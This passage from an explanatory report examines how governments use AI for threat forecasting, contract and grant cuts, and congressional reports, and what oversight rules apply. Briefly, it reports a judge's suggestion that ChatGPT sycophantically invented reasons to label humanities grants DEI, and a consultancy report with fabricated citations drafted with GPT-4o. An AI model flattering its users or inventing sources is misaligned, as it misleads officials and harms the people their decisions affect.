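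Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to existing data, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat a three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points on 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the machine was a statistical model, and needed 28 per cent fewer human judgements. It beat the vote by 4.5 points on 422 questions from ForecastBench, where the machine was the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human forecasters were members of the public, so trained analysts might have narrowed the gap.

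In all six datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree, so a government that cared only about accuracy on these questions would have left the humans out. The tree is for governments that require a person to approve every decision. The usual way to get that approval is to let people freely accept or reject the machine's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, which did not include geopolitical forecasts, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than this usual method, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When the machine was correct, second analysts, who had not already given an answer, sided with it 71 per cent of the time, whereas people whose first answer conflicted with correct advice adopted the advice only 34 per cent of the time.

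The tree produces a yes or a no, which can hide the most important information about a threat, its probability. A machine that outputs "yes" only above 50 per cent will output "no" for a 10 per cent chance of an attack. An agency can set a lower cut-off, which will catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, but it needs some way to choose that cut-off.

### When a 10 per cent risk justifies action

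The 67 per cent threshold for the tankers in the Kell Strait came from a general rule, which is to act when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose protecting an embassy costs £5 million, an attack on an unprotected one does £100 million of harm, and protection always works. The threshold is then 5 per cent. If protection prevented only half the harm, it would be 10 per cent.

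Now suppose a system puts the risk at 10 per cent in each of 1,000 cases. The totals, in millions of pounds, depend on whether it is right:

| True risk | Cost of protecting every embassy | Harm if none has protection |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 2,000 |

In this example, wrongly ignoring the forecast costs more than wrongly trusting it. If the true risk is 2 per cent, a government that trusts the forecast spends 5,000 to avert expected losses of 2,000, so it wastes 3,000. If the true risk is 10 per cent, a government that ignores the forecast saves 5,000 but has expected losses of 10,000, so it ends up 5,000 worse off.

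An official who cannot tell which of these two situations applies should act if there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the system is right, because the average risk reaches 5 per cent at that point. Acting on a forecast that is probably exaggerated can therefore be sensible. By the same rule, the border warning system described earlier, whose alarms were right 1.8 per cent of the time, would not justify protecting an embassy at this price, though it would justify a precaution that cost £1 million.

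An error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true risk is 10 per cent and the system puts it at 40, the government protects the embassy either way. Overconfidence can put a human estimate on the wrong side, just as it can a machine's. When the officials in Friedman's surveys gave a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, it was true 32 per cent of the time. If protection cost £20 million, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and officials who trusted their own estimate of 10 per cent would wrongly leave the embassy unprotected.

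### Limits of the argument

All this assumes some evidence that the machine is more accurate. For a common threat, such evidence can build up fairly fast. If each unprotected embassy really had a 10 per cent risk of attack, 29 of them would all escape attack less than 5 per cent of the time, so a run that long would be good evidence that the forecast was too high. There is no such record for a blockade of Taiwan. The method that Tiwari and colleagues tested leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved, which for invasions could take centuries. Without that feedback, officials can't learn when to override the machine either.

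Officials have no better record of predicting invasions than the machine, so when the machine has no record, neither has earned deference. The government can still look for precautions that are worth their cost at any plausible probability of invasion, such as moving a few tankers early, and put off the expensive ones until it knows more.

An adversary can also make a good record misleading. A system may have forecast Norland's operations correctly for years because Norland always cancelled leave beforehand. Once Norland's admirals learn that the system relies on this, they can cancel leave to cause a false alarm, or grant it as usual before a real attack. The system earned its record in cases where nobody had manipulated the evidence. Human analysts fall for planted evidence too, but an enemy who can buy the same commercial model can privately test a deception on it as often as necessary.

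The confirmation tree offers limited protection here. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice directly, and when the AI was right, it was about 10 points more accurate. The tree is therefore the better method only when the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. An AI can easily meet that standard on ordinary cases, but a successful deception could push its accuracy below 53 per cent on the cases the enemy cares about.

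Even if each agency is right to rely on the best model, it may be a mistake for all of them to rely on the same one. Suppose five allied agencies use different systems, each of which misses one attack in five. If the errors are independent, all five agencies will miss the same attack about once in 3,000 attacks. If they all use the same system, they will all miss one attack in five, even though no agency has become less accurate. They would also raise the same false alarms at the same time, and each might take the others' alarms as confirmation.

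A somewhat worse system can therefore be worth having. If one agency uses a model that misses one attack in five, and another uses an independent model that misses one in four, only 5 per cent of attacks get past both. Real systems will share some errors, so the benefit is smaller. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did best because they made different mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, by Berger and colleagues, reports calculations in which the tree could no longer beat both the machine and a human vote, whatever their accuracy, once people and machines were assumed to give nearly identical answers.

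Even a perfect probability is not enough to decide whether to act, because the threshold for acting depends on values. Two ministers can agree that the risk is 10 per cent and disagree about how much harm to civilians abroad should count, or how much to spend on protecting diplomats instead of hospitals. Sending ships may also provoke a war. If sending them has a 3 per cent chance of causing £100 million of harm, the expected cost of acting rises from £5 million to £8 million, and the threshold rises from 5 to 8 per cent.

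Some apparent errors of judgement may be disagreements of this kind. A person who refuses to call someone a liar based on a machine's prediction scores lower in an experiment that counts only correct answers, but may reasonably think a false accusation is worse than a missed lie. An official who rejects a forecast should therefore say whether the objection is to the probability or to the consequences of acting on it, because a better forecasting record addresses only the first objection.

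## AI recommendations on public spending

To turn a threat forecast into a budget request, defence ministry planners usually choose a scenario, work out what forces they would need to meet it, and price those forces. Officials also use AI more directly, to identify contracts and grants the government could cancel.

### From a forecast to a price

In an invented example, an air force expects an enemy to fire 200 missiles at its bases in the first week of a war, a figure that may itself come from a simulation. Planners want two interceptors for each missile, at $4 million apiece:

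200 × 2 × $4 million = $1.6 billion

The original forecast was 100 to 400 missiles, so the cost could range from $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion. If planners put only the middle figure in the request, the number of missiles will look as certain to the finance ministry as the price of an interceptor. A summary can easily omit the range, just as the West Midlands Police's account omitted "apparently".

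Suppose the forecast gave a 25 per cent chance of 100 missiles, a 50 per cent chance of 200 and a 25 per cent chance of 400. The average is then 225 missiles, and the interceptors needed to stop them would cost $1.8 billion. An estimate based on the middle figure of 200 missiles would be $1.6 billion, which is $200 million below the average cost because the range extends further above 200 than below it.

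The ministry also needs the range to decide how many interceptors to buy. If two interceptors always stop a missile, the same rule that applied to protecting an embassy gives these thresholds for each $8 million pair:

| Pairs of interceptors | Chance of needing each pair in a war | Harm per missile that would justify buying |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 100 | 100% | $8 million |
| Next 100 | 75% | about $11 million |
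| Last 200 | 25% | $32 million |

The request for $1.6 billion is therefore right only if each missile that gets through would do between about $11 million and $32 million of harm. The ministry should spend $3.2 billion if each would destroy a $100 million aircraft, and should buy no interceptors at this price if each would leave a hole in a runway that costs $5 million to fill.

These figures are also correct only if war is certain. If the chance of war before the interceptors wear out is only one in ten, the harm needed to justify each purchase is ten times higher, unless the interceptors also help to deter an attack. Planners can easily forget this probability because they start from a scenario where war has already begun.

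Errors in different steps of the estimate multiply. If the enemy really has 100 missiles and two interceptors are enough for each, the air force needs $0.8 billion. If planners assume 200 missiles and three interceptors for each, they will ask for $2.4 billion, three times what is needed, although neither assumption looks outrageous.

A legislature has to approve a single sum, but it can approve the spending in stages. It could buy 400 interceptors now and pay the manufacturer to keep enough spare capacity to build another 400 quickly. Legislators can see the value of that option only if they know the threat could reach 400 missiles. This is one reason that quality rules for government models, such as Britain's Aqua Book, call for analysts to communicate uncertainty.

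### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, to help the VA with its review. He had no experience in health care or government. On his second day he finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts, according to ProPublica, which obtained his code and the list of those it flagged.

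Lavingia said that nobody could have reviewed the contracts by hand in the 30 days allowed. At half an hour each, reviewing the department's roughly 76,000 contracts would have occupied about 160 of its nearly 500,000 employees for eight hours a day throughout that period.

The tool used an OpenAI language model in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" (Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel) or not. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words, according to ProPublica's companion article on the tool's instructions. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it.

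Lavingia instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag services that were several layers removed from it, that staff could easily provide themselves, or that related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He did not define DEI or explain which services a hospital depends on. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without information about normal prices. It flagged more than 500 contracts for work that the department could bring in-house, although Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the department from hiring people to do it.

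The results were often absurd. The model flagged internet connections for the department's offices because they were "multiple layers removed" from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had found no details of that contract, and the model treated it as administrative support. Lavingia could have prevented that error with a rule that sent any contract with missing details to a person.

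The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times, and the correct values were available in a public database. Lavingia told ProPublica that the department's staff later corrected these errors.

ProPublica found that changes to the instructions in response to mistakes dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one addition probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool was not "aggressive enough". Developers who correct only misses will tend to produce more false alarms, as would operators who adjusted a border warning system only after attacks.

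The tool's effect on actual spending is much harder to establish. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 overall but did not publish a full list. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were among those cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The headline of GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) therefore goes further than the evidence. If the department had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on the tool's list. The real overlap may be much larger than two dozen, but the public figures are not enough to determine how many contracts the department cancelled because of the tool.

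Lavingia's main defence is that people reviewed the list. He said the department ended no contract "without human review", and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." A department spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. If staff did correct the $34 million figures, at least some of this review was real.

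But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours, and no more than 255 characters (about 40 words), to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. If the same limits applied to the AI's list, a hospital manager would have had to explain within them why ceiling lifts need maintenance.

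Lavingia also described putting the munchable contracts at the top of the list. That order helps reviewers catch useful contracts that the model wrongly flagged, but it does not help them find wasteful ones that the model missed among the other 97 per cent.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds work such as biographies, archives and historical research. In early April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, and the recipients sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to give an unusually detailed account of how officials used a chatbot to cut spending.

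The endowment's staff had already rated its recent grants as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE officials assigned to the agency, wanted to find more grants to end among those rated as having no connection. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and include an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure what definition ChatGPT was using. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

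The words "at all" set a very low bar, since most work in the humanities concerns some group of people. Some of the answers did not clear even that bar:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| Digitising old books with movable flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
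| Recovering ancient texts attributed to Moses | It offers insight into "Jewish thought" |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It preserves "underrepresented voices" |

McMahon thought that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them, which would be sycophancy. This is a guess, but someone could test it by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and a neutral question. If far fewer answers were "Yes", the wording would explain most of the original "Yes" answers, whether ChatGPT was trying to please Fox or taking "at all" literally.

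Nobody had told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, that ChatGPT wrote the explanations, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let projects continue where the explanation showed no connection to DEI. He added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE, but in practice McDonald lacked the power to correct the errors he saw.

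DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. Officials who ended roughly 97 per cent of grants can have relied little on software to choose between them. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and another senior official said DOGE had made clear that it was also targeting grants unrelated to DEI. The case is therefore weak evidence that officials deferred to ChatGPT's judgement. It is better evidence that a chatbot can quickly produce an official-looking reason for a decision people already want to make, as Copilot seems to have done for West Midlands Police.

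McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. They violated the constitution's protection of free speech by discriminating against particular viewpoints, and its guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to disqualify projects. DOGE also had no legal authority to end the grants.

The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it," in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and saw no distinction between it and the government. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and decided what a "Yes" would mean for a grant.

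The ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI to review grants. All three grounds would have applied equally to a list Fox drew up by hand, and he had begun with keyword searches for terms such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay". An agency that used a language model to look for duplicate payments, within its own legal powers, would be in a much stronger position.

The use of ChatGPT came to light in the case only because McMahon ordered the government to disclose more. The government's first submission contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and it later produced about 3,700 more. McMahon did not yet know about ChatGPT when she temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025. The letters ending the grants did not include ChatGPT's explanations, so the grant holders had no chance to rebut them at the time. A scholar who is told only that a project no longer fits the agency's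 priorities cannot point out that a chatbot misread the project's description.

McMahon's order requires the government to withdraw the grant cancellations and bars it from spending the money on anything else. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency has begun restoring the grants. In August, McMahon also ordered that 2.5 per cent of the money be held in reserve for possible legal fees, so the recipients may pay part of the cost of reversing the cancellations.

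### Reports to Congress

Legislators are supposed to catch bad spending decisions, and they depend heavily on what departments tell them. Congress required more than 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from about 500 in 2000. On 12 June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that an official could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and have it draft such a report in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026, transcript).

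Michael gave this as an example of what the department's AI portal can do, but he did not name a report or describe how anyone had measured the time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had said in April that a short-staffed team used the portal and called the result its best report in five years. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that Glassman did not identify that report either. The team was praising its own work, so the praise is little evidence that the report was accurate.

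Even if the figures are right, the saving is small for an organisation of this size. Cutting 195 hours from each of 1,400 reports would free about 273,000 hours a year. That is the work of about 150 full-time staff, in a department that has more than 3 million people and has requested a budget of $1.5 trillion. The department could spend another 50 hours checking each AI-drafted report and still save almost three-quarters of the original time.

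When an interviewer asked about hallucinations, Michael replied that there are "risks in everything" and pointed to the department's policies and to an hour of training from Google that 50,000 people had signed up for. That is about one in 30 of the 1.5 million people he said were using the tools. He did not describe any check on the reports themselves, and Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* found it unclear how the department reviews their accuracy.

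A legislator who reads that an interceptor programme is on schedule usually can't open the programme's files to check. If the statement is a hallucination, the error may go unnoticed until the interceptors fail to arrive. Omissions are even harder to spot. A model that drafts from the papers an office uploads will not mention a critical test report that the office left out. A person who spends 200 hours on a report may leave it out too, but has more time to learn that it exists, perhaps from a colleague who ran the test. The draft could also omit the range of 100 to 400 missiles, leaving Congress with only the middle figure when it votes on the money.

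There is still a good case for using AI here. Congress often gets these reports late, and a prompt report with a few small errors may help legislators more than a perfect one that arrives after the vote. Much of the 200 hours may go to collecting and formatting text, which a language model does well. But faster drafting will not remove all the delay. Ars Technica cites a GAO finding that the Pentagon can take three to six months just to identify what Congress has asked for and assign each report to a team.

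Nobody has published a comparison of errors in reports drafted with and without AI. Congress could get one by having its auditors check a random sample of reports against the underlying records. If one report in 20 contained a serious false statement, an audit of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditors would need access to the original records and would have to look for missing facts as well as false ones.

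### Deloitte's refund

An Australian case shows how an outsider can catch such errors. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the country's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report was about an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

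Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of the language model GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Ars Technica reports that KPMG, another large consultancy, withdrew a report on AI in business after the research group GPTZero found false claims in its case studies.

The Australian department said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, since consultants can reach sound conclusions from interviews and system records and then support them with bad references. But if Deloitte could remove the false references without changing any recommendation, the advice was never based on them, and an official who had counted them as evidence would have been too confident in the advice.

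The refund gave Deloitte a reason to check more carefully next time, though it covered only part of the fee and none of the cost of any decision based on the errors. Congress has no similar financial leverage over a report that the Pentagon writes itself. Rudge could find the false references because the report was public and he knew the field. A classified report on missile defence will not reach a reader like him unless someone with a security clearance is assigned to check it.

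## Rules on who must check AI-produced analysis

No single law in the United States, Britain or the European Union determines who must check an AI-produced threat analysis. The rules depend on whether the analysis takes the form of an intelligence report, a simulated war, a cost model or a program that scores members of the public, and several of them predate chatbots.

### American intelligence reports

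The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysis in numbered directives. These are internal orders, so outsiders generally can't enforce them in court.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for how analysts write up their work. Among other things, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, assess other plausible explanations and explain any change from earlier judgements. To avoid confusion, they must also keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that a blockade is unlikely", for example, may remember only "high confidence".

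The standards apply to a report whether a person or a language model drafted it. Each agency head must ensure that reports meet them, train analysts in them every year and run a programme that reviews the agency's reports. ODNI also reviews reports across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress. An analyst who thinks a report is biased can complain within the agency and then to an independent ombuds at ODNI.

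Directive 203 sets no penalty for a report that fails review, and the reviews do little for someone who has already acted on the report. Agencies usually have colleagues or managers read a draft before release, but the directive does not require a second person to open the sources first.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, at least makes that check possible. Analysts must add an endnote for each source a judgement depends on, so that a reader with the right clearance can find the original. In the invented Norland report, the claim that six minelayers were taking on fuel would need an endnote pointing to the satellite image, and anyone who opened the image would see no sign of fuelling. The endnote should also lead to the most original usable source, so an analyst who has read only a chatbot's summary of an intercept should find the intercept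 itself.

ODNI encourages but does not require analysts to add a short statement of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate one another. This statement would be the directive's best protection against circular reporting.

A chatbot-drafted report could fall outside these requirements in several ways. The directive covers only the types of report that each agency has put on a list. It also defines a "disseminated analytic product" as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". Read literally, that definition excludes a report that an analyst circulated without any review, which is the kind that most needs the sourcing rules. And in a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, an agency may send out a report without its sources, as long as it reissues the report with them within 30 days. That exception is reasonable, because waiting for the sources could delay a warning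 until after an attack, but it also means that a navy could board a ship because of a report weeks before the sources are provided.

The agency must keep the finished report, and it must keep a record of any short-lived source, such as a phone call or a chat transcript, for at least a year. A chatbot session seems to count as a short-lived source if the analyst relied on it. A year is long enough to investigate most mistakes, but too short to judge a forecaster of rare events. If the model's estimate was 40 per cent and the analyst published 70, the finished report would preserve only the 70.

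In December 2024 ODNI signed another standard, on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it covers generative AI and that agencies are to limit the sharing of open-source data nobody has evaluated. According to a summary by Pangea Research, a finished assessment needs full citations with notes on quality, but an agency's internal research files need no formal citations. If so, another analyst could find a chatbot's summary in those files and mistake it for evidence.

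ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the only one of the three written specifically to govern AI. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the material, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must also test their systems for unexpected changes in performance, audit them periodically and enter each model in a register.

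ODNI did not define "substantially influenced". An analyst who rewrote every sentence of a chatbot's draft might decide not to label the report, even if the chatbot had supplied the conclusion. The agencies also audit their own systems, and their own staff must be able to verify the results.

Directive 505 largely exempts free public chatbots if the agency has not modified them and staff use them lawfully. The directive would not require an analyst who asked one for background on Norland's navy to tell readers. An analyst who pasted secret intercepts into the chatbot would lose the exemption, because that would break other rules. The gap in disclosure is widest for ordinary questions about public information, which is how the false claims in the West Midlands case seem to have begun.

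### What is left of the 2024 framework

Directive 505 relies on two documents that President Biden's administration issued together in October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25 and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others. One ban, directly relevant to threat reports, prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning clear enough for readers to recognise that it was.

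ODNI required the intelligence agencies' common rules on AI risk to include the framework's bans and safeguards. An agency could waive the minimum safeguards for itself but had to report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but a companion document to Memorandum 25 is the most obvious example of such guidance, so the framework is almost certainly no longer in force. *AI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence agencies' website, still listed the framework in July, probably because nobody had updated the page.

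The status of Directive 505 is less clear. The June memorandum does not cancel it, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived web page, still listed it in July alongside Directives 203 and 206, under a notice that the agencies' policies were under review. Its bans on certain uses and its minimum safeguards depend on the framework, so an agency's lawyers could now reasonably argue that they have lapsed. The duties to label AI output and to let staff reject it should stand until ODNI changes them, because they do not rely on the framework.

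Congress has required the director of national intelligence to keep the agencies' AI rules up to date, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, so the agencies can't be left without a policy. The June memorandum also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. That policy does not appear to be public. Officials may have missed the deadline or restricted the text.

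The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" only for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, none of which a false forecast about a foreign navy would breach. It covers accuracy under a separate heading, where it requires reliable systems and calls for testing but does not name anyone to check a particular report. Under the same heading, it states that suppliers must not be able to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help with checking, because an agency needs to know about such changes to keep a separate forecasting record for each version.

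In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, sees merit in the new memorandum's approach, which brings testing inside the national security agencies and leaves accountability with the people who already hold authority. The Biden administration had sent the testing of advanced models to a civilian standards body, on a voluntary basis. Nguyen also wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. The history of the 2024 framework supports his case for legislation, since another president withdrew it after less than 20 months.

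### British intelligence assessments

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, part of the Cabinet Office, sets common standards for analysts across the British government and maintains the Probability Yardstick. These standards are Britain's nearest equivalent to Directive 203. The government created the post after the 2004 Butler review of intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The review found that a public dossier did not make clear enough how limited the underlying intelligence was.

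This guidance is professional advice, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty. An analyst who ignores it risks criticism from reviewers and managers, much as a careless American analyst does. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues recommended that the guidance also cover when to tell decision-makers about the use of AI, which implies that British analysts then had no settled rule on labelling like the American one.

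### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Pentagon's rules for simulations are more demanding on paper. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), sets them out. It took effect on 17 September 2024, replacing a 2009 version, and was still on the Pentagon's website in November 2025. The instruction requires three steps, which the simulated island invasion described earlier can illustrate.

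Verification means checking whether the program does what its designers intended. The analysts meant the program to count the invasion as a success only if at least 12 of the 20 ships arrived. If a programmer found that it counted 11 arrivals as a success, that would be a verification error.

Validation means checking whether the simulation represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use. The program could pass verification and still fail validation. Someone would have to compare the 50 per cent chance assumed for each ship with missile tests or past battles, and check whether one event, such as a radar failure, could help many ships at once.

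Accreditation is an official's decision to accept a simulation for a specific purpose. The official needs a statement of what problem the user wants to solve, how the user will run the simulation, and what kind of output it will produce.

The purpose matters because a simulation can be good enough for one question and useless for another. Suppose the defence ministry is considering better missiles that would cut each ship's chance of getting through by ten percentage points. If each ship's chance is now 50 per cent, the missiles would reduce the invasion's chance of success from 25 per cent to 6. If each ship's chance is actually 60 per cent, they would reduce the invasion's chance from 60 per cent to 25. The missiles help a great deal in both cases, so an official might accredit the simulation for comparing purchases. But the official should refuse to accredit it for telling a minister how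 likely an invasion is to succeed, because the answer without the new missiles could be 25 per cent or 60.

The instruction also gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final word in validating how simulations represent foreign forces, and the head of each service or command the final word on how they represent its own. The record must include the version of the simulation, the intended use, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations and the identity of whoever accredited it. These rules apply to the joint commands that plan wars and to software that contractors develop for the Pentagon. A planning system such as Thunderforge should therefore need validation and accreditation for any simulation that supports a decision.

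The instruction states no penalty for a commander who uses an unaccredited simulation. It also lets officials adjust the effort to the decision's importance and risk. That flexibility is sensible for a training exercise, but an official in a hurry could abuse it. Analysts may estimate a simulation's uncertainty as supporting evidence for accreditation, but the minimum record does not require a numerical estimate. Although the record must list the simulation's limitations, the instruction does not require a briefer to put them next to the percentage on the slide.

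Language models make validation much harder. If a model plays a Chinese admiral, the Defense Intelligence Agency must judge whether the admiral is realistic, with little to check it against. A supplier's update creates a new version that may behave differently. The instruction also advises analysts to consider a simulation's history of use, but a long history can be misleading. Davis and Blumenthal found military organisations accepting new models because they agreed with old ones, and a long history of use would also have counted in favour of those old models.

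### The West Coast rail franchise

British rules on government models grew out of a failed railway contract. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had won the franchise to run trains on the West Coast main line, beating the existing operator, Virgin. Virgin went to court. In October, officials preparing the defence found serious errors, and the transport secretary cancelled the competition. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee estimated the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

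The errors concerned a loan that each bidder had to promise in case its revenue fell short. Riskier bids required larger loans. Officials calculated the amounts with a model that the department had developed for a different purpose. The model's figures were in constant prices, which exclude future inflation, but officials treated them as cash sums that included it, so the loans were much too small.

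The effect of such a mistake grows over a long contract. At 3 per cent inflation, something that costs £100 million today will cost about £147 million in 13 years, so a guarantee of £100 million would cover only about two-thirds of it. Officials could have made this error even with a perfectly programmed model, because the error was in how they used its output. In the Pentagon's terms, the model might have passed verification, but nobody should have accredited it for setting the loans. Bidders could not catch the mistake because the department had not given them enough information to reproduce the calculation.

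The government then asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review the models on which departments relied. His 2013 report identified more than 500 "business critical" models. It recommended that each have a single senior official responsible for it throughout its life. Advice to ministers based on such a model should summarise the checks and confirm that this official is content with them. The head of each department, who answers to Parliament for its spending, should confirm every year that a suitable system of checks is in place.

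The Treasury turned these ideas into general guidance in the Aqua Book, first published in 2015. The commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what decision it must support. The analyst designs and carries it out. An analytical assurer, who must be someone other than the analyst, confirms that suitable checks have been done and tells the commissioner about any remaining weaknesses. The amount of checking should be proportionate to the risk.

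Of all these rules, the Aqua Book and the Macpherson recommendations come closest to placing a check directly before a decision. Under them, an assurer could have asked why the interceptor request discussed earlier left out the range of the missile forecast, and the minister would have received the answer with the advice. But the Aqua Book is guidance for government analysis and carries no penalty of its own. A department that neglects it faces embarrassment before auditors and MPs, usually after the money has been spent. It is also easier to apply to a spreadsheet with a known owner than to an analyst's single conversation with a chatbot, which perhaps nobody thinks of as a model.

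### AI in civilian government

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. NSPM-11 still treated it as current in June 2026. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects in writing, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

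Agencies had a year to comply, so the memorandum came too late to govern the reviews of veterans' contracts and humanities grants in early 2025. Even now, a similar review might avoid its strictest rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs insisted that staff had examined every contract before cancelling it. If so, its lawyers could argue that staff judgement, not the AI's list, was the principal basis for each decision.

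An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that they would increase overall risk or seriously impede important work, but the agency must report the waiver to the budget office. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including the bans on prohibited uses, and that experts were alarmed. The department's policy can't override the budget office's memorandum, but the extra protections the department had promised now depend on one official.

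Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether to fine public bodies.

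These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

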